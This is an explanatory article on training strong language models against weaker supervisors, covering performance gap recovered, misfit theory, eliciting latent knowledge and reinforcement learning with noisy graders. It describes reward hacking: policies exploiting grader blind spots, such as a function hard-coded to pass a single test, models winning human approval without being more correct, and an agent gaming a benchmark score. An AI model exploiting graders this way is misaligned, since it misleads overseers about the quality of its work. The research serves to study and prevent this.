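# Training Strong Models Against Weaker Supervisors: When They Learn the Intended Task and When They Exploit the Supervisor's Errors

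## What it means to train a model against a weaker supervisor

A language model learns a task from a supervisor, which can be a person, a program or another model that either supplies answers or scores the model's own. In most of machine learning, the supervisor is better at the task than the model, at least when training begins. For example, an image classifier learns from scans that a radiologist has labeled. But current language models can often already solve problems that their supervisor cannot solve, or cannot check in the time available, and developers still have to train them on whatever signal the supervisor can give.

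A weak supervisor provides the training signal for a model more capable than itself. It may be a person with ten minutes to review a long program, or a small language model. Researchers use small models in place of people because the experiments are cheap and because researchers can measure the results against correct answers they already have. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, proposed the small model as a stand-in for future human supervisors of models far more capable than they are. The paper gives a million lines of complicated generated code as an example of work that nobody could reliably check.

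Suppose a user wants a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. A common wrong program sorts the list and always returns a single middle element. A hurried reviewer runs it on the list 3, 1, 2, gets 2, and approves it. A small model might approve it too, because sorting and taking the middle looks like the right method. The strong model was trained on many correct versions in pretraining, its initial training on a very large body of text, and can work out that the program returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, where the median is 2.5. Whether it uses that knowledge after training depends a good deal on how the reviewer's judgment is conveyed to it during training.

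### Training on the supervisor's labels

In supervised fine-tuning, the supervisor labels the examples before the model trains on them. The reviewer marks each of, say, a thousand short programs "correct" or "incorrect", and these marks are the weak labels. The strong model, now called the strong student, reads each program and assigns a probability to each of the two words. The training procedure computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the supervisor's label, and adjusts the student's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty.

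The reviewer marked the flawed median program "correct". A student that recognizes the bug and gives "correct" a probability of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 2.30, while a student that gives it 0.9 incurs 0.11. Training therefore pushes the student toward the reviewer's mistakes in the same way as toward the reviewer's good labels, and the data doesn't show which labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly will imitate the supervisor exactly and do no better. Any improvement has to come from an imperfect fit and from pretraining, which may make the correct labels easier to fit than the wrong ones.

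### Training on the grader's scores

In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes its own programs without a target to imitate. A grader gives each program a score, called the proxy reward, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. The true reward is the score the designers would give if they could check everything perfectly.

For code, the grader is often a script that runs the program on a set of tests. For mathematics, it is often a script that compares the final answer with an answer key. Where no script will do, developers use a judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to assess answers. They may also use a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer they will prefer. The policy trains against these predictions because people are too slow to score every output. This is reinforcement learning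 from human feedback, or RLHF. Its proxy reward is two steps removed from what the designers want, so *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person short of time thinks it is, and what score the model imitating that person gives it.

Every one of these graders makes mistakes, in two directions. A false positive is a wrong output that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, define a rate for each:

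$$\rho^+ = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \rho^- = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right})$$

A script that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", which is a false negative. Some judges approve a response containing only a colon, which is a false positive and a worse error during training.

To see why, it helps to follow one common algorithm through a step. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the policy write a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in that paper's experiments. The grader gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward, $\bar{r}$, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $s$:

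$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

The policy then becomes more likely to write answers with a positive $A_i$ and less likely to write the others. To keep each update small, training caps how much the update can gain by changing an answer's probability and penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose a group of eight median programs contains two correct programs, the single-middle-element program, and five that crash. The reviewer's one test accepts three of the eight, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each accepted program gets $A_i = 1.29$ and each crashing program gets −0.77, so training reinforces the flawed program as strongly as the two correct ones. On a harder question, where seven answers fail and the only accepted one is a false positive, that answer gets 2.65 and is the only one training reinforces. If the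 grader accepts all eight answers, or none, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Training on fixed labels differs from training against a grader mainly in whether the student can influence the supervisor's errors. With fixed labels, the supervisor has made all its errors before the student learns anything. With a grader, the student's own outputs determine which errors the grader can make, and each false positive makes similar ones more likely. A grader's blind spot does no harm if the student never produces the flawed output it would miss, but it becomes exploitable when the student can produce that output often enough for training to reinforce it.

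### Correcting, copying and exploiting errors

A model trained this way can respond to its supervisor's errors in three ways. The quickest way to tell them apart is to track the proxy reward, the true reward, and the model's agreement with the supervisor together, where agreement is how often the model gives the answer the supervisor would have given. With fixed labels, the model's fit to those labels serves as the proxy reward.

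| Outcome | Proxy reward, or fit to the labels | True reward | Agreement with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | Good but imperfect | Above the supervisor's own level | High where the supervisor is right, low where it is wrong |
| Copying | Close to the maximum | About the supervisor's own level | High everywhere, errors included |
| Exploiting | Rises | Stalls or falls | The supervisor accepts outputs it would not have produced |

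A student corrects its supervisor if it marks the flawed median program "incorrect" despite the training label, and copies the supervisor's error if it marks the program "correct", as the reviewer would. If the grader is instead a script that always runs the same single test, a policy can exploit it with a function that returns 2 whatever the input, which passes the test and earns full reward. The policy isn't copying a reviewer's mistaken belief about medians, because no reviewer would have written that function or thought it was correct.

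Reward can rise while correctness falls because the proxy reward counts wrong answers that the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) writes the share of accepted answers as the share that are right plus the share that are wrong but accepted. Suppose a policy begins with 30% right and 10% wrongly accepted, for a reward of 0.40, and ends with 20% right and 50% wrongly accepted, for a reward of 0.70. The paper also proves that the record of such a training run, including every prompt, output and score, has the same distribution whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong. The logs therefore can't show whether the verifier accepted wrong answers, and someone has to check a sample with a more accurate method than the verifier.

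Experimenters measure a weak supervisor's errors with a stronger grader that takes no part in the training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of three sizes on medical questions against a weak judge and used a panel of stronger judges as the reference. The rate at which the weak judge wrongly gave credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training. The judge stayed the same throughout, so the rate rose because the policies' answers changed.

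### Measuring how much a student recovers

In the fixed-label case, researchers mostly report a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR), defined by Burns and colleagues. Calculating it requires three accuracies, all measured on test items with known correct answers: the accuracy of the weak supervisor, of the student after training on weak labels, and of a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels, which serves as the ceiling.

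$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the reviewer judges 70% of programs correctly, the student 82% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means training on weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is worse. PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is small. With a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 72%, a one-point error in measuring the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

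A PGR of 0.6 also does not show how many of the supervisor's errors the student corrected and how many it copied. Suppose the test has 1,000 programs and the reviewer is wrong about 300 of them. The student might get 160 of those 300 right, repeat the reviewer's verdict on the other 140, and make 40 new mistakes on programs the reviewer judged correctly, for a total of 820 right answers. PGR reflects only the net gain. The student's rate of agreement with the supervisor helps to separate correction from copying. With yes-or-no labels, agreement minus the supervisor's accuracy equals the share of copied errors minus the share of new ones, in this case 80% − 70% = 14% − 4%. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy therefore proves that the student has copied some errors.

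The PGR also doesn't show where the student's accuracy came from. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial in which AI agents searched for training methods with a high PGR. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, and had the strong model choose that answer without using the weak teacher. Anthropic disqualified the entry, whose score would have looked like successful learning from a weak teacher.

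### Reporting what is known and predicting what the supervisor believes

Burns and colleagues want the student to "learn the intent of the supervisor, but not to imitate ...". But the training data contain only programs and labels, not the supervisor's intent, and the only evidence of what the student learned is its answers on a test. When the student marks the median program "incorrect", it may have worked out that the labels were about whether code does what the user asked. It may instead have learned to predict the verdict of a somewhat more careful reviewer, or it may not have trained long enough to pick up this reviewer's shortcut. All three would lead to the same answer on this program, but to different answers on programs that nobody can check.

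*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the standard account of this ambiguity. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and a second component, the reporter, answers people's questions using the prediction model's internal state. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the camera image may look fine even though the prediction model's internal state reflects the swap. People train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure what happened. This training could produce a direct translator, which puts what the prediction model has inferred into human terms and, after the swap, answers that the diamond is gone. It could also produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the camera image and answers that the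 diamond is safe.

If every training label is right, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training data and so have the same loss. If the labellers make even one mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake. For example, the reviewer labelled the median function "correct", which rewards the human simulator for agreeing and penalises the direct translator for calling the function incorrect. More careful labellers do not remove the problem, since a reporter can fit their labels by simulating a more careful person.

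*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) formalizes this argument as theorems, and one of its cases is an engineer who labels code. It calls a model that learns to predict the grader an "evaluation simulator", since the grader need not be a person. It proves that if the grader's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that is optimal for the training score under all changes of circumstance is an evaluation simulator. A grader that makes no mistakes during training still does not guarantee an honest agent if it would err somewhere outside the training data and the training method has no preference among equally capable agents. An honest agent here is one that reports its own best guess, right or wrong, so a test with an answer key, which measures only whether answers are right, does not measure honesty.

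It is less clear how much of a concern this is for real training. Real students are not optimal under all circumstances, so we can't use the first theorem to estimate how often they become simulators, and the second shows only that a bad outcome is possible. Christiano and colleagues were deliberately reasoning about the worst case. They suggest that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 training examples, training can clearly tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Weak supervisors in experiments often mislabel a fifth of their examples or more, which is thousands of times that rate, so anyone who treated the worst case as a forecast would expect students to copy these supervisors nearly every time.

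Burns and colleagues found that their large models almost always became more accurate than the small models that had labelled their training data. Wen and colleagues, however, found that after reinforcement learning on a stand-in for human approval, models won noticeably more approval from human reviewers but got hardly any more answers right.

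## Theory of learning from a weaker teacher's labels

Theorists usually call the weak supervisor the teacher. A student can be more accurate than its teacher only if it disagrees with the teacher mostly where the teacher is wrong. The labels don't show where that is, so theorists have looked for other reasons the student would disagree there. The simplest possible reason is that the student may be unable to reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes.

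### The misfit inequality

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) studied a student with frozen internal features. Fine-tuning adjusts only its last layer, which combines those features into a single number. The labels are also single numbers, and the training loss is the squared difference between prediction and label.

Let $f$ be the true labels, $w$ the weak labels, and $V$ the set of functions the student can reach by changing its last layer. Let $\|a-b\|^2$ be the squared difference between two functions $a$ and $b$, averaged over inputs. Given enough labeled examples, training produces the function $s$ in $V$ that is closest to $w$.

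The result needs two assumptions. The set $V$ must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$, which holds for a linear last layer. And $V$ must contain the truth, so that some setting of the last layer would get everything right, even if nobody knows which. Then

$$\|s-f\|^2 \;\le\; \|w-f\|^2 - \|s-w\|^2$$

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the *misfit*, which is the disagreement between student and supervisor that remains after training.

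The proof is short. Since $V$ is convex and contains both $s$ and $f$, it contains every point on the line between them. Take a small step of size $t$ from $s$ toward $f$. The squared distance from the new point to the labels is

$$\|w-s\|^2 - 2t\langle w-s,\, f-s\rangle + t^2\|f-s\|^2$$

where $\langle a,b\rangle$ is the average product of $a$ and $b$ over inputs. This can't be smaller than $\|w-s\|^2$, because $s$ is already the closest point in $V$. When $t$ is tiny the last term hardly matters, so $\langle w-s, f-s\rangle$ can't be positive. In other words, the labels and the truth lie at an angle of at least 90 degrees as seen from $s$. Now write the supervisor's error as a route through $s$:

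$$\|w-f\|^2 = \|w-s\|^2 + \|s-f\|^2 - 2\langle w-s,\, f-s\rangle$$

The final term, with its minus sign, is zero or positive. Dropping it gives the inequality.

Suppose a supervisor counts the bugs in two programs. The true counts are (3, 0) and the supervisor's labels are (2, 4). The student's features are all zero for the second program, so its predictions have the form $(t, 0)$ whatever its last layer does. Training picks $t = 2$. In squared error summed over the two programs, the supervisor's error is $1 + 16 = 17$, the misfit is 16, and the student's error is 1. The inequality is an equality here, as it always is when $V$ is a whole line or plane through the truth.

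If the student's features instead let it predict any pair of numbers, training picks (2, 4). The misfit is then zero and the student's error is 17, so the student no longer improves on the teacher.

The whole gain came from the second program, where the student could not represent the supervisor's error. The error on the first program was simulable, meaning that the student could represent it, and the student copied it in full. The inequality holds for any labels, however bad, but the gain it guarantees is only as large as the part of the labels that the student fails to fit.

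### Beyond squared error

Language models usually choose between words or classes, and they are trained with a negative-logarithm penalty called cross-entropy. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) showed that the same geometric argument works for a broad family of penalties that includes cross-entropy, with two complications. First, misfit becomes a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on the order of the two. Ordinary training weights the comparison by the supervisor's probabilities, but the theorem needs training that weights it by the student's. Second, the argument needs a convex set of classifiers, and linear layers that output probabilities don't form one, because the average of two such classifiers is generally not a classifier of the same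 kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by training a weighted average of many last layers, 100 in their experiments.

They then had the smallest GPT-2 model label four text datasets for its three larger siblings. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss on the true labels. All the students had a lower loss than their supervisor, but the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. Under the inequality, the gain must be at least as large as the misfit if the student can represent the truth. These students couldn't, since they had a substantial loss even when trained on correct labels. The theorem also covers only the loss, and the proof doesn't guarantee that accuracy improves as the loss falls, though it usually does.

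### Why extra capacity can help or hurt

Computing misfit requires no correct answers, but misfit equals a gain only if the truth lies in $V$. If the labels stay at (2, 4) and the student at $(t, 0)$, but the true counts change to (3, 3), the supervisor's error falls to 2. The student still predicts (2, 0) and its misfit is still 16, but its error is 10. Charikar and colleagues produced this case deliberately by having a larger network supervise a smaller one, and the misfit then matched the accuracy that the student lost.

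Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a student whose reachable functions form a linear space. Let $e = w - f$ be the supervisor's error, and let the subscript $\perp$ mark the part of a function that the student can't represent. Then

$$\text{gain} = \|e_\perp\|^2 - \|f_\perp\|^2$$

The student's gain over its supervisor equals the supervisor error it can't represent minus the part of the truth it can't represent. This is $16 - 0 = 16$ in the first bug example and $1 - 9 = -8$ in the second.

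Giving the student enough capacity to represent the second program raises its error from 1 to 17 if the truth is (3, 0), and lowers it from 10 to 2 if the truth is (3, 3). In general, each new direction the student can represent brings in both the truth and the supervisor's error along that direction, so it helps only if the truth is larger than the error. A stronger student therefore tends to gain if its features suit the task, but will copy the supervisor if it is stronger only in being able to fit anything. A test by Charikar and colleagues supports this. When they cut the pretraining data for both networks from ten tasks of 2,000 examples to five tasks of 250, the small network learned better features than the large one, and the two swapped roles.

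Li and Cai prove that a developer cannot, in general, tell from the labels and the student whether the student is better or worse than its supervisor. In one of their examples, the inputs, weak labels and trained student are identical in two possible worlds, and the misfit is 1 in both. In one world the component that the student dropped was correct, and the student is worse than its supervisor by 1. In the other it was wrong, and the student is better by 3. Correct labels can distinguish the two worlds, but even unlimited unlabeled data cannot. When a developer is choosing among several supervisors, the number of correct labels needed depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student's representation. The most accurate supervisor is also not always the best one to learn from. In one pair of cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but their students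 have errors of 3 and 6.

When some correct labels are available, misfit can help choose among students. Charikar and colleagues had eight small networks label a dataset of molecules by how readily they dissolve in fat, and trained the same large student on each set of labels. They then picked the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit was smallest. That difference was 0.90, and the chosen student's error was 1.07, the lowest of the eight. All eight students had errors between 0.04 and 0.17 higher than the difference predicted, so it was useful for ranking students but was not an upper bound on their error.

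### Correcting labels from neighboring examples

A large language model can represent almost any single labeling mistake, so inability alone can't explain why a student doesn't copy its teacher's mistakes. Even when a student can copy a mistake, doing so may add more error than it removes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) builds its theory on this idea.

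Their example uses a very crude supervisor. It labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and gives no label if they tie. A positive review that complains about the horrible weather outside the cinema gets the wrong label, but a paraphrase that calls the film incredible gets the right one. A student that treats the two as nearly the same text will give them the same answer. If most such neighbors have correct labels, the student fits the training labels better by classifying the mislabeled review correctly.

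Lang and colleagues turn this into two conditions. The first, robustness, requires the student to give most examples the same label as their neighbors, which here are paraphrases. The second, *expansion*, is a condition on the data. Enough of the mislabeled examples must have a neighbor in any reasonably large set of correctly labeled examples on which the student is right. With an expansion constant of 0.8, if that set contains 90% of the correctly labeled examples, more than 72% of the mislabeled ones must have a neighbor in it. If the student gives every neighbor the same label as the example in the set, it corrects more than 72% of the supervisor's mistakes. A second theorem uses the same idea for *coverage expansion*, where the student does well on examples that the supervisor never labeled, because those examples have labeled neighbors.

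Whether any of this happens depends on the student. One that merely counts words can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then reproduces the rules exactly and has nothing to go on in the other reviews. For a better student, Lang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a network pretrained to represent the meaning of sentences. They estimated the expansion constant separately for each class, and took the worst of five training runs:

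| Reviews that are really | Expansion constant | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Student's error where the rules gave no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected the supervisor on negative reviews but not on positive ones, as the theorem had predicted with upper bounds on the student's error of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones. This is a single small experiment, and the search for the worst-expanding set was heuristic. But it is one of the few attempts to measure a condition of the theory on real data, and it shows that a student can correct its supervisor's errors on one class and copy them on another.

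### Regularization and pretraining

Training methods are usually biased toward simple solutions, often through a penalty on the size of the model's weights, and theorists call any such bias regularization. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) describe three ways in which regularization or pretraining can help a student outperform its teacher.

In the first case, the supervisor and student are linear models of the same size, and the supervisor has learned from noisy labels. If the supervisor's penalty on large weights was too small, it has fitted some of the noise, and a student with its own penalty can reduce the effect of that noise. The best penalty for the supervisor in this model is the variance of the noise multiplied by the number of parameters per training example. The student can beat the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was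 below this value.

In the second case, pretraining has already pointed the student toward the kind of answer the task needs, so the student's penalty is lighter in that direction. If that direction is close enough to the truth, the student can beat even a supervisor with the ideal penalty.

The third is closest to how people usually explain weak-to-strong generalization. Moniri and Hassani compare it to holding a conversation in a new language, which takes vocabulary, grammar and logical reasoning. Vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to the language, while reasoning is hard to learn but useful everywhere. In the mathematical version, the truth is the sum of an easy component and a hard one. The supervisor learns only the easy component. The student already has the hard one from pretraining, and a single training step on the weak labels adds the easy one while leaving the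 hard one in place. Moniri and Hassani warn that further training on the same labels can make the student lose the hard component. Their theorem describes which components appear in the student's weights and does not bound the student's error.

A student can outperform its supervisor without pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2026)* lists four theoretical studies in which a student that starts from random weights does so. In these studies, the advantage comes from the student's size, regularization, or early stopping.

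### Too few labels and too many

The number of weak labels also affects how well the student learns. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) analyzes a supervisor trained on so few correct labels that its accuracy is barely above chance (50%). The student's features include all of the supervisor's, so it could imitate the supervisor perfectly. It also has more features than training examples, and it fits every weak label exactly. Wu and Sahai prove that, as the problem grows, the student's accuracy still approaches 100% if it has enough weak labels, but stays near 50% if it has too few.

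This works because the student's features give more weight than the supervisor's to a small group of directions, and one of those directions determines the true answer. The weak labels lean slightly but consistently toward it, while the supervisor's errors are spread over a great many other directions. What counts is the ratio $\lambda$ of the true signal in the student's final classifier to the noise in it, since

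$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\lambda)$$

A ratio of 1 gives 75% accuracy and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%. With enough weak labels the ratio keeps growing.

The lesson of the bug example therefore needs qualifying, because a student can gain from errors that it could have represented, provided that training on a limited number of labels leads it to a solution without them. A student that fits every training label can also still disagree with the supervisor on new inputs, and the misfit in Charikar's theorem is disagreement over all inputs.

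Wu and Sahai expect a third regime, in which the student has so many weak labels that it learns to imitate the supervisor, but they don't prove it. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove something like it for linear regression. Their student has the same features as the supervisor and no penalty on its weights, and it trains until it fits its labels completely. It beats the supervisor only in a certain range of label counts, because it misses the signal with too few labels and learns the supervisor's noise with too many. For some kinds of data the range extends up to the number of parameters, and for others it splits in two. If the student has more features than the supervisor, then whichever is scarcer, labels or features, filters out the supervisor's noise, and adding more of the other does no harm. They also cite a 2025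 study by Busbridge and colleagues, who saw the upper end of this pattern in real language models. Beyond some point, extra labels from the supervisor drove the gain toward zero even when the student was much more capable.

The size of the gain can also be limited, depending on the model. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes a supervisor that has unlimited data and errs only because its network is small. The student reproduces the supervisor unless training stops early, and at best its error is the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 therefore can't produce a student with an error below 0.01. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026)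 studies supervisors that learn from limited data, where this limit doesn't apply. There the student's error can fall with more data as fast as any method allows, even when the supervisor's own error doesn't fall.

### Labels that cannot respond

These results come from simplified models, and some of the simplifications probably understate the gains in practice. For example, most of the proofs assume the student's features are fixed, but Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when they updated the whole model instead of only its last layer.

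A more serious limitation is that the labels don't depend on the student's output, whereas a grader's verdicts do. The theory can describe a student that corrects or copies the supervisor's errors, but not one that exploits them.

The proof of the misfit inequality requires fixed labels, because it relies on $s$ being as close as it can get to a fixed point $w$. Suppose that the student in the bug example instead wrote a report on each program, and the supervisor scored the reports by how convincing they were. There would then be no $w$, only a score that depends on what the student writes. The student's inability to represent the supervisor's count of 4 bugs would no longer protect it, because a false report could get the top score without containing any mistake that the supervisor would have made alone.

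## Theory of maximizing a weaker grader's reward

Training a student on a fixed wrong label pushes it toward that answer, most strongly when the student gives the answer a low probability. The student computes each answer's probability from scores called logits. If it gives the labeled answer probability $q$, a training step raises that answer's logit in proportion to $1-q$, so the effect weakens as the student adopts the mistake.

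A live grader's errors work the other way round. For a policy with a separate logit for each answer, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give the average push on an answer $y$ as

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the policy's current average reward. Suppose the policy writes the function that always returns 2 once in a thousand attempts, the test script accepts it, and the average reward is 0.4. The push is then 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006. The push is zero if the policy never writes the function, and it grows as the function becomes more common. At a probability of 0.3 and the same average reward, the push is 300 times as strong.

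### Random errors

The simplest kind of bad grader makes random errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on the question or on anything else about the answer. A right answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. A policy that is right with probability $p$ has an expected reward of

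$$p(1-\rho^-)+(1-p)\rho^+ \;=\; \rho^+ + Jp, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. Every answer's expected reward includes the constant $\rho^+$, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average, leaving $J$, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers. A reviewer who accepts 30% of wrong programs and rejects 20% of right ones has a $J$ of 0.5. Right programs still score higher on average, though the gap is half what it would be with a perfect reviewer, and a policy that is always right still gets the highest expected reward. At $J=0$ the rewards carry no information about correctness, and below zero they favor wrong answers.

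Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a model of GRPO training. If $b$ is the share of wrong answers to a question, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in the simplest case, with one right and one wrong answer,

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

The sign of $J$ alone decides whether $b$ shrinks to zero or grows to one, so when $J$ is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at $J=0.5$ takes about twice as many steps. That is right while the policy answers about half its questions correctly, but their formulas imply a longer delay near the end. With a perfect grader, a nearly perfect policy's rewards hardly vary, so dividing by a small $\sigma$ amplifies the remaining signal. False negatives keep the rewards varying,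 which weakens this amplification. With the reviewer's error rates, reducing wrong answers to 1% takes more than four times as long as with a perfect grader, and reducing them to 0.01% takes about forty times as long.

They tested the theoretical model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on Python problems and flipping the test results at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems on the first try. After 1,410 steps it solved 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% at $J=0.7$, 13.4% at $J=0$ and 0.16% at $J=-0.1$. The direction of change matches the formula. The runs were too short to show that noisy and clean training converge to the same result.

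At $J=0.3$, the result was 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. In the model, this difference comes from $\sigma$. When most answers are wrong, a grader that accepts 30% of right answers and no wrong ones gives mostly zero rewards, while one that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives highly variable rewards. At the starting accuracy, $J/\sigma$ is more than twice as large for the first grader.

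The result also requires that the policy sometimes answer a question correctly, because otherwise training has nothing to reinforce. If training penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting model, its accuracy settles between its starting level and 100%, and noise lowers that final accuracy as well as slowing progress. Some models also do worse than the formula predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, against 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where $J$ is still 0.4.

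Two graders with the same error rates can give different training signals. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared flipping the results of a whole group of answers at once with flipping them separately. Suppose that on each question the grader has a 30% chance of accepting every wrong program in the group, and a separate 20% chance of rejecting every right one. Then 56% of groups keep the correct ranking, 6% have it reversed, and in 38% all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing. The average signal is 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.5, which is $J$ again. Separate errors, by contrast, mix up the ranking within a group. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, and its best score was 0.90 with no flips. With 10% of results flipped, it was 0.89 when they flipped whole groups and 0.85 to 0.86 when they flipped answers or single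 tests separately. They redrew the noise each time a question came up, so the grader had no consistent errors for the policy to exploit.

### When a wrong answer pays better than an honest attempt

The formula fails when the grader has a blind spot, because the grader is then more likely to accept some wrong answers than others. The following derivation is an illustration, not an experimental result. It assumes that the policy can answer each question in two ways. It can make an honest attempt, which is right with probability $p$ and which the grader judges with the random error rates above, 0.3 and 0.2. Or it can write a wrong answer in a particular style, which the grader accepts with probability $s$ on every question. The derivation also assumes that the policy can always produce this style, that training responds only to reward, and that the grader never changes.

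An honest attempt earns $0.3+0.5p$ on average and the style earns $s$, so the style pays better when

$$p < \frac{s-\rho^+}{J} = \frac{s-0.3}{0.5}$$

If the grader accepts the style half the time, using it earns more than an honest attempt only when $p$ is below 0.4. If the grader accepts it 90% of the time, using it always earns more, because even a policy that is never wrong earns only 0.8. If the grader accepts it no more often than any other wrong answer, using it never earns more.

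The break-even point helps show which errors are exploitable. Random errors give every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance, so no style has an advantage. An error is systematic if that chance depends on the question or on something about the answer. Whether a systematic false positive is exploitable depends partly on how well honest attempts do. In this example, a style accepted half the time is exploitable on hard questions but not on easy ones. It may also stop being exploitable during training, since improving from $p=0.3$ to $p=0.6$ raises the policy's expected reward for honest attempts from 0.45 to 0.60, above the style's 0.5. Whether the style takes over first depends on how often the untrained policy writes it, which Egashira and colleagues found to matter a great deal in experiments with planted errors.

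A positive $J$ before training therefore doesn't guarantee that $J$ stays positive. Suppose honest attempts succeed half the time, and the style that the grader accepts nine times in ten makes up 1% of the policy's answers. The measured false-positive rate is then 0.31 and $J$ is 0.49, nearly the same as for a grader with only random errors. As the style replaces other wrong answers, the false-positive rate rises toward 0.9 and $J$ falls toward −0.1, although the grader hasn't changed. Gupta and Joshi consider the largest gap in the field to be the lack of a theory for such errors comparable to the one for random errors.

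### Errors tied to the question and errors tied to the answer

A grader's errors differ in how widely they apply. A question-tied error makes the grader accept a particular wrong answer to a particular question, for example because the answer key has a wrong entry or because the tests for a median function never use a list of even length. An answer-tied error makes the grader accept answers of a certain form whatever the question, as when a judge approves a lone colon.

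If we consider each question separately, reinforcement learning mostly filters the answers that the policy already gives. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result about training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum, training multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers to a question by the same factor. Suppose the untrained policy writes a correct median program 20% of the time and the flawed single-middle-element program 5% of the time, and the grader rejects everything else it writes. After training with a weak penalty, the policy writes the correct program about 80% of the time and the flawed one about 20%, the same four-to-one ratio as before training.

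Actual training takes gradient steps, often with little or no penalty, and these favor whichever accepted answer is already more common. With one right answer and one accepted wrong one, and with separate parameters for each, the wrong one gains on the right one only if it starts ahead. A real policy's answers share parameters, and then it can gain from behind. Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which the wrong share of accepted answers grows:

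$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + h\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2 > 0$$

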